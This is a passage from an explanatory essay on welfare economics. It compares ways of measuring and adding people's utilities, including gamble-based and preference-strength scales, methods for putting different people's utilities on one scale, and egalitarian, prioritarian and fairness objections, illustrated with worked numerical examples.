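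For farmers like these, adding vNM utilities would favour people who already have more, as in the earlier example where vNM utility was the square of welfare. A single correction would not work for everyone, either. Smidts found no significant overall change in intrinsic risk attitude between the two years, but individual farmers' results in the first year correlated only weakly with their results in the second. A decision maker who measured Ada's intrinsic risk attitude once and used it to convert her ratings a year later might therefore be badly wrong.

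*Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) reached a different result with money. The researchers recruited 50 economics students in France and excluded three who gave erratic answers. Each student answered questions about gambles and about strength of preference, starting from 5,000 francs (about 850 dollars).

For the gambles, they looked for the amount that made two options equally good to each student. One option gave a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, and otherwise 2,000. The other gave a one-third chance of the unknown amount, and otherwise 1,000. The average answer was 8,048 francs. They then replaced the 5,000 with each student's answer and repeated the question until they had six steps. Each step makes up for the same loss, which is getting 1,000 francs instead of 2,000 when the gamble fails, so all six should be equal in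 utility.

To measure strength of preference, the researchers took the student's first step and asked which amount would improve on its higher figure as much as that figure improved on the lower one. They repeated the question until they again had six steps. The table shows the average amounts in francs.

| Utility | From gambles | From strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
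| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the five differences was statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.118 to 0.211), but all five were in the same direction, and the last was about 12 per cent. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that students gave too much weight to the first step when they judged strength of preference, because every later question referred back to it. That would stretch the later steps without changing the curve's shape much. The average shapes of the curves fitted to each student's answers didn't differ significantly either.

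The researchers also checked their scale against two simpler sets of questions, which 34 of the students answered. In both sets, students named a sure amount that was as good as a gamble. Their answers agreed with the table when the chance of the better prize was one-third, but not when it was two-thirds. For a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the student's top amount and otherwise 5,000 francs, the average sure amount was 13,329 francs. According to expected utility theory, that amount has a utility of 4/6, but in the table the amount with that utility is 18,023 francs.

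Abdellaoui and colleagues resolve this with prospect theory, a theory of how people actually choose, on which they treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. For a gamble with a chance p of x and otherwise a smaller gain y, the value is

w(p)U(x) + (1 − w(p))U(y),

where w(p) is the weight that the person gives to the chance p. Earlier studies had found that people on average treat a one-third chance as about one third, but a two-thirds chance as only about 0.51. With these weights, 13,329 francs should have a utility of 0.51, not 0.67, and all four methods then give curves that don't differ significantly. Stalmeier and Bezembinder had found a similar agreement in 1999 for health, with gambles and judgements about how much of the time someone suffers from migraine.

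This may also explain part of the disagreement with older studies. Abdellaoui and colleagues say that researchers making the classical comparisons assumed expected utility, so they attributed all caution about gambles to the utility function, including caution that comes from how people treat probabilities. Two methods of measuring utility with gambles could then differ from each other as much as either differed from strength of preference.

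I think the experiment is encouraging for measuring utility but doesn't help Harsanyi's theorem much. The utilities that matched strength of preference come from prospect theory. A person who gives a two-thirds chance a weight of 0.51 violates the independence axiom, so they have no vNM utility for the theorem to add. If the decision maker assumes expected utility anyway, the resulting scale agrees with strength of preference for some gambles and disagrees for others.

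The agreement is also only between averages. The answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of over 14,000 francs for the last amount on both scales, and the researchers found nothing significant when they analysed students individually. But a sum requires numbers for each person. If half the users were intrinsically cautious and half intrinsically bold, the averages could match even though every user's two scales differed. The researchers also note that students may have answered the gamble questions by thinking about strength of preference, because both methods required them to give the next in a series of equal steps.

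### Can anyone observe strength of preference?

Many economists would object to using preference strength at all, whether or not it matches people's choices between gambles. If Ada chooses a flat of 45 square metres over one of 30, her choice shows which she prefers but not how strongly. The economist Roy Allen wrote in 1935 that comparisons of preference strength could be made only by introspection "or by questioning others about their experiences". Economists who wanted to study only what people choose therefore had a reason to ignore such comparisons.

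Baccelli and Mongin separate three claims in the ordinalist position: utility merely represents preferences, preferences merely rank options, and choices reveal nothing more than this ranking. Lange and his followers gave up the second claim but kept the third, so they had to rely on introspection. The philosopher Patrick Suppes gave up the third as well and tried to base comparisons of preference strength on choices. Baccelli and Mongin cautiously defend this possibility and find his suggestions about choice without risk especially valuable.

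Suppose Ada spends half of each year in a flat of 20 square metres and the other half in one of 45. She can have either the first enlarged to 30 or the second enlarged to 70. If she doesn't mind which, we might infer, without using a lottery, that her preferences for the two improvements are equally strong. But this inference assumes that she adds up the value of the two halves of the year and counts them equally. If she mainly wants to avoid a large contrast between her two homes, her choice will mislead us. The earlier attempt to replace a coin toss with divided airtime needed the same kind of assumption.

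We can learn something about preference strength even from an ordinary ranking. If Ada prefers 70 square metres to 45 and 45 to 30, then moving from 30 to 70 must be a greater improvement than moving from 30 to 45, whatever utility numbers represent her ranking. *Ordinal utility differences* (Baccelli 2024) shows that a ranking settles which of two changes is greater when one contains the other, or when one is an improvement and the other makes things worse. For two changes involving four different options, 16 of the 24 possible strict rankings settle the comparison. The other eight leave it open, because both changes go in the same direction and either don't overlap or overlap only partly.

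Baccelli also proves that the comparisons we get this way already satisfy the main structural axioms for preference strength, apart from completeness. One of these axioms says roughly that if each part of one change is at least as great as the corresponding part of another, then the whole change is at least as great too. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson called this axiom an arbitrary restriction and saw no reason why people's preferences should obey it. On Baccelli's account it is not arbitrary. To get from a ranking to a full cardinal scale, we add the assumption that a person can also compare the changes that the ranking leaves open. We often need those comparisons, for example between moving from Amsterdam to Bangkok and moving from Bangkok to Cardiff.

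Economists originally left preference strength out because they could explain what consumers buy without it. That is a good reason to leave it out of a theory of demand, but a decision maker who has to trade Ada's interests against Ben's needs more than their rankings. Allen also concedes that we can ask people how strong their preferences are, and we can check their answers for consistency, as in the fourth step of building Ada's scale. The French experiment gives some further evidence that such answers aren't meaningless, since on average they matched a scale derived from gambles.

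Gambles avoid the problem less well than the objection suggests. The French students chose between hypothetical gambles because the sums were too large for the researchers to offer for real, so both scales came from asking questions. Even if we observed real choices, we would still need a theory to turn them into utilities. A sure 13,329 francs had a utility of 0.67 on one theory and 0.51 on the other.

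## How can different people's utilities be put on one scale?

Suppose we have measured, with or without gambles, how strongly Ada and Ben each prefer one outcome to another. Each person's scale still has its own unit, so we can multiply all of Ada's numbers by ten, or all of Ben's, without misrepresenting anything they told us.

| Outcome | Ada | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ada × 10 | Sum with Ben × 10 |
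|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 12 | **13** | 22 | **121** |
| Q | 3 | 9 | 12 | 39 | 93 |
| R | 4 | 6 | 10 | **46** | 64 |

P has the largest total if one of Ada's units counts for less than 1.5 of Ben's, Q if it counts for between 1.5 and 3, and R if it counts for more than 3. So the sum rule can select any of the three outcomes, depending on how we compare their units.

Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor Harvey's theorem about preference strength determines the weights. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, add that Harsanyi's conditions apply to one set of preferences at a time, so the weights may change when people's preferences do. A decision maker could give Ada less weight because she has "bad taste", or more because few people share her preferences.

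Even if we decide to weight everyone equally, we still have to choose each person's unit, as Brandl (2020) points out in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*. The invariance theorem discussed earlier leads to equal weights, but it assumes a common unit.

### From worst to best

An obvious way to choose units is to give each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Adding up the results is called relative utilitarianism. Ada's utilities for P, Q and R become 0, 0.67 and 1, and Ben's become 1, 0.5 and 0. Q has the highest total, 1.17, against 1 for each of the others. Multiplying Ada's original numbers by ten now makes no difference.

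This calculation needs cardinal numbers but doesn't involve chance, so we could do it with ratings. But the main formal arguments for the method all use lotteries. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens 1999) derives the method from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The main change is to drop the requirement that the social ranking ignore how strongly people prefer things.

Karni and Weymark (2024) give a shorter argument in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. They measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by the difference in expected utility on the 0–1 scale. Their impartiality condition says that if Ada prefers one lottery as strongly as Ben prefers the other, and everyone else is indifferent, the two lotteries are equally good overall. By Harsanyi's theorem, the decision maker is already using a weighted sum of utilities. If both preferences have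 strength 0.3, switching from Ben's preferred lottery to Ada's adds 0.3 times Ada's weight and subtracts 0.3 times Ben's. Since the lotteries are equally good, these changes must cancel, so the weights are equal. This last step doesn't depend on chance, so someone who accepts Harvey's theorem could use it with preference-strength utilities instead.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that equal differences on the 0–1 scale matter equally. Karni and Weymark present this as an ethical judgement that treats people as if they had the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". That seems reasonable in a vote, where we may not want to ask who would enjoy winning most. It is much less reasonable if Ada's worst outcome is death and Ben's is ugly wallpaper.

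The scale also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose we add either S, which gives Ada a utility of 1 and Ben 0, or T, which gives Ada −11 and Ben 6.

| Outcomes on the list | Total for P | Total for Q | Total for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 1 | **1.17** | 1 |
| P, Q, R and S | 1 | 1.42 | **1.5** |
| P, Q, R and T | **1.8** | 1.43 | 1 |

Outcome Pareto ranks R above both S and T, so neither is a serious option. But S widens Ben's range, which makes the differences between P, Q and R look small on his scale, and T does the same on Ada's. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing this sensitivity to dominated options in 1951, and avoids it by scaling utilities over only the outcomes that outcome Pareto doesn't rule out. This removes S and T, but it would keep an outcome with utilities of (−11, 12.1), which is barely better than P for Ben and terrible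 for Ada. Adding that outcome makes P win.

We also have to decide whether to include outcomes that are possible but not available when scaling utilities. Peitler and Schlag discuss David Pearce's example of a choice between two options for five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we scale utilities over x and y alone, x totals 4 and y totals 1. If we also include outcomes in which each of the other children dies, 1,000 toys might be worth 0.999 to each of the four, so y totals nearly 5 and x still totals 4.

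Peitler and Schlag derive both methods from conditions on lotteries. If we scale over the available options, we can ignore people's preferences about everything else, but a new option can change how we rank the old ones. If we scale over all possible outcomes, the ranking doesn't depend on what is available, but it does depend on preferences about outcomes that nobody can choose. Peitler and Schlag show that no method avoids both kinds of dependence if the decision maker satisfies the vNM axioms, lottery Pareto and impartiality. The kindergarten example suggests that scaling over all possible outcomes is better, though someone then has to decide what counts as possible.

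### The spread of a person's utilities

We could instead divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how far the numbers typically lie from their average. It is about 1.25 for Ada's utilities and 2.45 for Ben's. The totals are then 5.70 for P, 6.08 for Q and 5.66 for R, so Q again has the highest total.

Like 0–1 scaling, this method needs cardinal numbers but no lotteries. Its advantage is that it sets each person's scale using every outcome, not just the best and the worst, so one extreme outcome on a long list has less effect. On a short list the effect can still be large, and adding S to P, Q and R makes R win here too.

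The method has a further problem, which 0–1 scaling avoids. Suppose Ada and Ben are choosing between the cinema, the beach and the museum. Ada would enjoy only the cinema and Ben only the beach. If each person's utility is 1 for the outing they enjoy and 0 for the others, their standard deviations are equal and the cinema ties with the beach. Now suppose we list the north and south ends of the beach separately, although neither person cares which end they visit. Ada's standard deviation falls to 0.43 and Ben's rises to 0.5. Dividing by these gives the cinema a score of 2.31 and each end of the beach a score of 2, so Ben loses because we described his favourite outing in more detail. To prevent this, we would have to decide how much weight to give each outcome, much as if we were assigning probabilities.

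A related method requires each person's utilities to add up to 1. Kopec and Wang use it in *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, in a Harvard class where students rate four snacks. In the outing example, Ben would have to split his 1 between the two ends of the beach, so each end would score 0.5, while the cinema would score 1.

### The smallest difference a person can notice

In 1881 Edgeworth proposed a unit based on perception: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, develop this idea using a model by Luce. Nobody can taste the difference that one grain of sugar makes to a cup of coffee, but enough grains make a difference that anyone can taste. In Luce's model, a person therefore prefers x to y only if

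u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where δ is the smallest difference they can notice. Dividing each person's utilities by their own δ gives everyone the same unit, one just-noticeable difference.

If δ is 0.5 for Ada and 3 for Ben, her utilities for P, Q and R become 2, 6 and 8, and his become 4, 3 and 2. The totals are 6, 9 and 10, so R wins.

Argenziano and Gilboa derive this rule from one main condition. If only one person's goods change, society prefers the change exactly when that person does. Society also treats differences below some threshold as too small to matter.

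1. Suppose Ada gains exactly δ, and nobody else's goods change. If she gained any more, both she and society would prefer the change. If she gained any less, neither would. So her gain must raise society's utility by exactly society's own threshold.

2. The same is true of Ben, however well off Ada is.

3. If two outcomes differ by a whole number of noticeable steps for each person, we can get from one to the other by changing one person's goods at a time. Each step up or down changes society's utility by the same amount, whoever takes it. Society therefore ranks these outcomes by the total number of steps.

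This argument derives both the sum and the weights using only outcomes that are certain. But it assumes that people care only about their own goods and that their utility has no upper or lower limit. It also assumes that society is no more sensitive to changes in a person's goods than that person is. If society could register smaller gains for Ada than she can herself, it could give her steps more weight than Ben's.

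The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had reached a similar rule in 1975 from a different condition, that society should prefer one option to another if at least half the people do and nobody prefers the other. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this allows society to take a cent from Ben, who doesn't notice, whenever Ada would notice receiving it. Their own condition never applies when two people's goods change at once.

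Counting noticeable differences often gives plausible results. A dollar makes a noticeable difference to someone who is starving, but probably not to someone who spends $500 a day. In other cases it seems unfair. If a connoisseur and a layperson are to share a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one, the connoisseur gets the fine one because they notice more differences between the two. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine, and that it may be worth giving them some now so they enjoy it more later. This reply doesn't cover people whose senses are permanently dull. It also doesn't show that a just-noticeable difference matters equally to everyone. Greaves raised a similar doubt about counting levels of happiness.

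The threshold is partly a convention. Psychologists usually set it at the difference a person detects 75 per cent of the time. If we required 90 per cent and Ada's threshold grew more than Ben's, her weight would fall relative to his.

### Money and other common units

If another dollar is worth the same to a person however many they have, we can measure their utility in dollars. We can do this without lotteries by asking how much they would pay to get one certain outcome instead of another. The usual justification for adding these amounts is that if one option has a higher total, the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off. If the gainers actually pay, outcome Pareto is enough to show that the option with the payments is better.

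Peitler and Schlag consider a firm that charges students $20 and adults $35. If the law required a single price, the firm would charge everyone $30. The table gives each group's consumer surplus, which is how much more its members were willing to pay than they did. It also gives each group's average utility on a scale from 0, if the price is too high for anyone to buy, to 1, if the product is free.

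| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total surplus | Students (0–1) | Adults (0–1) | Sum (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.50** |
| Single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | **$82,500** | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The total surplus is higher with a single price. If the adults then paid the students between $7,500 and $18,750, both groups would be better off than with separate prices. Without that payment, the students are worse off than with separate prices. If there are as many students as adults, 0–1 scaling favours separate prices.

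Adding dollars also tends to favour the rich, who can pay more for what they want. And if we measure utility in some other good, the result may change. Suppose Ada would swap one theatre ticket for three book tokens, and Ben would swap one book token for two theatre tickets. We can give Ada a ticket or give Ben two tokens. Measured in tokens, Ada's gift is worth 3 and Ben's 2. Measured in tickets, hers is worth 1 and his 4. (These are the numbers that Peitler and Schlag use to prove that consumer surplus depends on which good serves as money.)

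Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, work out in general when people's utilities can share a unit, using only how they rank outcomes. The unit can be any change that we can make in larger or smaller amounts and define without mentioning anyone's preferences, such as adding dollars or raising all consumption by some percentage. Let φₜ(x) be the result of adding t units of this change to outcome x. It is a common unit if every person's utility satisfies

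u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

wherever the change is possible. Caradonna and Raines prove that if such a unit exists, a decision maker who compares gains in a common unit and accepts the other conditions of the invariance theorem must use the sum rule. This gives the theorem's assumption about comparable gains a basis in people's preferences.

No common unit exists if there is an outcome from which no change would be better for everyone. Otherwise there may be many, and they can lead to different rankings. For people with vNM preferences who all want as much money as possible, one unit is a fixed shift of probability from the lowest prize to the highest, which leads to relative utilitarianism. Another multiplies each lottery's distance from the lowest prize by a fixed factor. The decision maker then adds the logarithms of people's vNM utilities, which gives the product rule. Caradonna and Raines accept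 that we need further economic or ethical reasons to choose between units.

They also show that the choice of unit can change which tax is better. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of them on the first of two goods. A tax on either good would raise the same revenue. If we measure each household's loss in money, using one set of reference prices, the total loss is 1.55 from taxing the first good and 1.31 from taxing the second. If the unit is instead a proportional change in consumption, the losses are 0.65 and 0.88, so taxing the first good is better. The results differ mostly because the richest household buys a lot of the first good, and its losses count for more when measured in money.

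Caradonna and Raines call the money total incoherent, because no common unit fits these money measures. That is a good reason not to treat the total as a neutral measure of welfare. But the proportional unit isn't neutral either, since a 1 per cent cut in consumption then counts as an equal loss for rich and poor.

### When we can compare only roughly

We may not know exactly how Ada's unit compares with Ben's, but still be confident that it is worth between 1 and 2 of his. We can then call one outcome better than another if its total is higher at every rate in that range. In the earlier example, Q beats R throughout the range, so we can reject R. P beats Q at some rates and loses at others, so we can't choose between them. If the range were 2 to 2.5 instead, Q would be best at every rate, and we could choose it without knowing the exact rate.

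*Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010) gives a general argument for this method. Any ranking of lotteries that satisfies versions of lottery Pareto, impartiality and independence must agree with the rough comparisons wherever those settle which option is better, and it may also rank options that they leave open. The theorem uses lotteries, but the method doesn't, and a companion paper by Pivato covers choices without risk.

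Pivato imagines that each person has a delegate who wants the same outcomes but is neutral about risk. He adds up the delegates' vNM utilities, to keep people's attitudes to risk out of choices that involve no risk. These utilities match the person's own utilities for outcomes that are certain. But to know which gambles the delegate would accept, we must already know how far apart those utilities are, so we learn nothing new about this from the gambles.

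### Combining choices instead of utilities

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) avoids the need for a common unit by combining people's choices. In its model, people and the decision maker may choose randomly. If everyone would choose A more often than B, the decision maker must do so too. A broader version of this condition makes the decision maker's choice probabilities a weighted average of everyone else's.

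Ada would always choose R and Ben would always choose P. With equal weights, the decision maker therefore chooses R half the time and P half the time, whatever units we use for Ada's and Ben's utilities. Q is a reasonable compromise, but the decision maker never chooses it because it is nobody's favourite. This method also brings back lotteries, since the decision maker has to choose at random.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey use their theory to support judging price changes by the median gain in money, rather than the average that economists usually use. The median doesn't require us to compare how much different people gain, and a few very large gains can't outweigh many small losses. But a very large loss can also leave the median unchanged. If we put the kindergarten children's gains and losses in dollars, giving four of them an extra toy and letting the fifth die counts as an improvement,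 because the median gain is positive.

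## Which ethical objections gain or lose force without lotteries?

The most familiar moral complaint about adding utilities is that the total ignores who gets what. Fleurbaey (2009) reports in *Assessing risky social situations* that many analysts consider this a fatal flaw. The complaint doesn't depend on chance, and Mongin and Pivato note that Rawls and Sen both made it about outcomes that are certain. Other complaints, about how a decision maker spreads chances or risks among people, make sense only if there are lotteries.

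### How risk helped Harsanyi answer egalitarians

If people rank lotteries by expected utility, a decision maker who doesn't use a weighted sum of their vNM utilities must violate either expected utility or lottery Pareto. Harsanyi called the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial", and in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978) he argued that policy decisions can't escape the axioms of expected utility. So he could accuse egalitarians of being irrational or of ignoring what everyone wants.

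Fleurbaey shows that both charges have some force. Suppose an egalitarian wants people's expected utilities to be equal, and climate change will either help the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. Either outcome would be much worse than no climate change. But if everyone is as likely to gain as to lose, it is possible that nobody's expected utility falls, and then this egalitarian would consider climate change harmless.

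The other kind of egalitarian cares about equality in the results. Suppose the numbers in the earlier choice between (36, 36) for certain and a coin toss for (100, 100) or (0, 0) are now Ada's and Ben's vNM utilities. A prioritarian who maximises the expected sum of the square roots of these utilities refuses the toss, although both want it and would end up equal either way.

Neither problem arises when every outcome is certain. Someone who adds square roots then has a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies outcome Pareto and separability. Harsanyi could reply that a good ranking of outcomes should also extend to gambles, but the prioritarian may not accept lottery Pareto for gambles that nobody is offering. If the numbers are ratings, there may be no conflict, as with the earlier prioritarian whose square roots turned out to be the users' vNM utilities. The objection about distribution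 gains force because its best-known answer is no longer available.

### Priority for the worse off

Suppose a treatment can raise either Ada's utility from 4 to 16 or Ben's from 64 to 81. Maximizing the sum means treating Ben, because he would gain 17 and Ada would gain only 12. A prioritarian who adds the square roots of people's utilities would treat Ada, because the square root of her utility would rise by 2 and the square root of Ben's by only 1.

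Rawls objected that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person. Someone who has a painful operation to improve their later health enjoys the benefit themselves. But if Ada goes untreated so that Ben can gain more, she gets nothing in return. A utilitarian can answer that Ben gets nothing in return if we treat Ada. Counting equal gains equally is one way to take both people seriously. Rawls's point shows that we can't justify a loss to Ada merely by pointing to the total, but it doesn't show how much extra weight her gains should have.

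Prioritarians care about how badly off Ada is in absolute terms, so they think her claim to treatment would be just as strong if Ben didn't exist. They therefore see nothing good in lowering Ben's utility to hers. An egalitarian who values equality for its own sake has to call this better in one respect, even if it makes things worse overall.

Utilitarians often reply that the sum already favours the worse off, because an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who has more. If Ada's and Ben's utilities are the square roots of the dollars they have, giving $10,000 to one of them yields a total utility of 100, while splitting it equally yields about 141. Mongin and Pivato call this argument a perennial idea of the utilitarian school, and add that its standard version assumes everyone has the same utility function, though later versions relax that assumption somewhat.

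If people get different amounts of utility from the same money, the sum can favour the person who is already better off. Suppose an illness halves the utility that Ada gets from any amount of money. (Sen used a case like this against utilitarianism in the 1970s.) Here is how four rules would divide the $10,000.

| Rule | Ada's money | Ben's money | Ada's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
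| Sum | $2,000 | $8,000 | 22 | 89 |
| Sum of square roots | $3,900 | $6,100 | 31 | 78 |
| Product | $5,000 | $5,000 | 35 | 71 |
| Leximin | $8,000 | $2,000 | 45 | 45 |

The sum rule gives Ada less money because she is ill, which leaves her with a quarter of Ben's utility. Diminishing marginal utility therefore answers the objection only when people benefit from goods in roughly the same way. The square-root rule also gives Ada less than half the money, so even a prioritarian may think moderate priority isn't enough.

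Another reply is that prioritarians count inequality twice. If an extra dollar does Ben less good because he is rich, his utility already reflects this, and taking its square root discounts the dollar again. This is a fair criticism of anyone whose only reason for the square root is that money matters less to the rich. But a prioritarian judges separately how much good the dollar does Ben and how much that good matters when he is already well off.

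Whether there is double counting can depend on where the numbers came from. Suppose Ada and Ben are cautious, so that their vNM utilities are the square roots of their welfare. A decision maker who adds the square roots of those utilities is adding fourth roots of welfare, which may give the worse off much more priority than intended. Similarly, a panel's ratings of how urgent it is to help each person may already include priority for the worse off. Ratings of how good each outcome is for a user don't raise this problem.

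Egalitarians can also contradict themselves without any gambles. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, describes someone who prefers (6, 6) to (5, 9) because it is equal, (6, 7) to (6, 6) because one person gains and nobody loses, and (5, 9) to (6, 7) because neither is equal and (5, 9) has the larger total. These preferences form a cycle. The example is a good reason to adopt a definite rule, but the rule needn't be the sum. Adding square roots ranks (5, 9) first and (6, 6) last, while leximin ranks (6, 7) first and (5, 9) last.

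### Absolute priority

The main premise in one argument for leximin is a condition due to the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose Ada is worse off than Ben under both of two options, and the choice affects nobody else. If one option is better for Ada and worse for Ben, Hammond's condition implies that it is at least as good as the other.

The sizes of the gain and the loss don't matter. The condition makes (1.5, 2.5) at least as good as (1, 1000), and outcome Pareto ranks (2, 3) above (1.5, 2.5), so (2, 3) is better than (1, 1000). Together with impartiality, these principles lead to leximin.

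We can defend the condition by asking who has the stronger complaint. If we choose (2, 3), Ben can complain that he could have had 1,000. If we choose (1, 1000), Ada can complain that she has 1 and could have had 2. A supporter of leximin thinks Ada's complaint is always stronger because she is worse off than Ben in both outcomes. A critic can reply that the size of a loss matters too, since leximin would lower a million people from 100 to 2 to raise one person from 1 to 1.01.

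Harsanyi also pointed out that someone who always tried to avoid the worst possible result could never fly to another city for a better job, because the plane might crash. Most of us accept a tiny chance of disaster for a substantial benefit. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, argues that Harsanyi and Rawls disagree largely about the continuity axiom, which requires that some small enough chance of the worst result be acceptable.

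Without lotteries, this version of continuity does not apply. The version used in the separability theorem still applies, because it concerns small changes in utility rather than small probabilities. It rules out leximin, but it is harder to support with everyday examples. When we board a plane, we accept a risk to ourselves for our own benefit, which doesn't show that a large enough benefit to Ben can outweigh a small loss to Ada. Leximin is therefore easier to defend when outcomes are certain, although its consequences for the million people are just as extreme.

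### A prize for one person

The fairness objection discussed earlier in connection with the impartial observer dates from 1967, when the economist Peter Diamond raised it against Harsanyi's theorem, though Mongin and Pivato note that Robert Strotz had already published similar examples. Suppose a prize gives a utility of 1 to whoever gets it. We can give it to Ada, or toss a fair coin to decide between her and Ben.

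| | Ada, heads | Ben, heads | Ada, tails | Ben, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ada | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 1 in every case, so the sum rule ranks the options equally. Diamond preferred the coin toss because it gives Ben a "fair shake". In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) give the example of a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally and have waited equally long. Many people would want to draw lots for it.

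Diamond's example challenges other rules besides the sum. If it is equally good for Ada or Ben to have the prize, both options lead to equally good results however the coin lands. Statewise dominance, applied to ties, then implies that the options are equally good. Fleurbaey points out that a decision maker who dislikes unequal results is also indifferent, since one person ends up with nothing either way. Diamond concluded that society's ranking shouldn't have to follow expected utility. Harsanyi replied that people who act for society should meet ordinary standards of rationality, but Sen objected that this assumes we already know what those standards are.

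Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, turn Diamond's view into an alternative theorem. They require society to prefer a fair coin toss between two equally good options when some people prefer one and some the other. They keep lottery Pareto and expected utility for individuals, but replace society's independence axiom with a weaker symmetry condition. Society's ranking then depends on a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. If Ada's expected utility is a and Ben's is b, one such function is a + b + ab. The coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5 and scores 1.25, while the gift to Ada gives her 1 and Ben 0 and scores 1.

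Without a coin toss, the only options are to give the prize to Ada or to Ben. Every impartial rule, including the sum rule, ranks these equally. Neither option is a lottery, so Diamond's complaint no longer applies.

Ben may still object if the decision maker gives Ada the prize because she is a friend. Broome suggests including this in the description of the outcome, so that losing to favouritism and losing after a fair procedure are different results for Ben. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, builds procedural fairness into the theorem in a similar way and shows that the resulting sum escapes Diamond's criticism. For example, if Ben's utility is 0.2 when he loses fairly and 0 when he loses to favouritism, the sum rule favours a fair procedure. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description, but doubt that this settles how to describe them without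 contradiction. Redescribing outcomes also doesn't answer the objection that unfairness is bad even when it doesn't affect anyone's utility.

Diamond's view can still affect how we rank outcomes that are certain if we also accept lottery Pareto. Suppose the numbers are vNM utilities and a third option gives Ada and Ben 0.5 each for certain. Both are indifferent between this option and the coin toss, so lottery Pareto requires the decision maker to be indifferent too. If the coin toss is better than giving Ada the prize, then (0.5, 0.5) must be better than (1, 0), although the totals are equal. A preference for fair chances then leads to a preference for equal results, which conflicts with ranking certain outcomes by their sum.

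Mongin and Pivato also report Sen's observation that Diamond's example is compelling only if we can compare how well off people are. If Ben would be much better off without the prize than Ada would be with it, tossing a coin for it hardly seems fairer than giving it to Ada.

### Critics who reject lottery Pareto

Harsanyi thought that someone who wants more equality than the sum provides should give up lottery Pareto rather than expected utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several philosophers and legal scholars who do this while accepting outcome Pareto, including Wlodek Rabinowicz, Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico.

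Fleurbaey argues for this position by comparing two options: giving Ada and Ben 2 each for certain, or tossing a coin that gives one of them 4 and the other 0. If the numbers are vNM utilities, both are indifferent. But the decision maker already knows that the toss will leave one person with 4 and the other with 0, and an impartial decision maker doesn't need to know which person gets which. If Ada and Ben knew how the coin would land, they would disagree about the toss, so they are both indifferent only because they don't know. Fleurbaey thinks the decision maker should instead give priority to what the loser would want if fully informed.

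Someone who reasons this way can reject a gamble that everyone involved wants to take. If the winner got 5 instead of 4, Ada and Ben would both want to toss the coin, but someone who disliked unequal results strongly enough would still refuse. Whether this is objectionable depends on how much authority we give people over risks they share, a question that doesn't arise when outcomes are certain.

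Adler and Sanchirico compare giving two people utilities of (3, 1) for certain with a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The toss gives each person an expected utility of 2, so their prospects are equal, but either result is less equal than (3, 1). Adler and Sanchirico prefer the certain outcome. Mongin and Pivato quote their advice to focus on "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects".

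To evaluate a gamble, Fleurbaey replaces each result with an equally good one in which everyone has the same utility, then averages those levels. If we judge results by adding square roots, (4, 0) is as good as (1, 1), so a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4), which always leaves one person with nothing, is worth 1. A toss that gives both people 4 or both 0 is worth 2, the same as (2, 2) for certain. Someone who evaluates gambles this way respects Ada and Ben's preferences whenever the two are sure to end up equal, unlike the prioritarian who refused to let them toss for (100, 100). Harsanyi's accusation against egalitarians is therefore too sweeping even when there are lotteries.

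But Fleurbaey's approach has a drawback when only some people face a risk. Suppose the numbers below are vNM utilities and the coin is fair.

| | Ada, heads | Ben, heads | Ada, tails | Ben, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ada gambles alone | 81 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Ada and Ben share a gamble | 59 | 59 | 19 | 19 |

Ada prefers gambling alone to not gambling, because it raises her expected utility to 41, and Ben is unaffected. Both prefer not gambling to the shared gamble, which gives each an expected utility of 39. It seems reasonable to respect these preferences, so Ada's gamble should be better than the shared one. But someone who adds the square roots of utilities prefers the shared gamble's result however the coin lands. The sum is 15.36 rather than 15.32 for heads, and 8.72 rather than 7.32 for tails, so by statewise dominance the shared gamble should be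 better.

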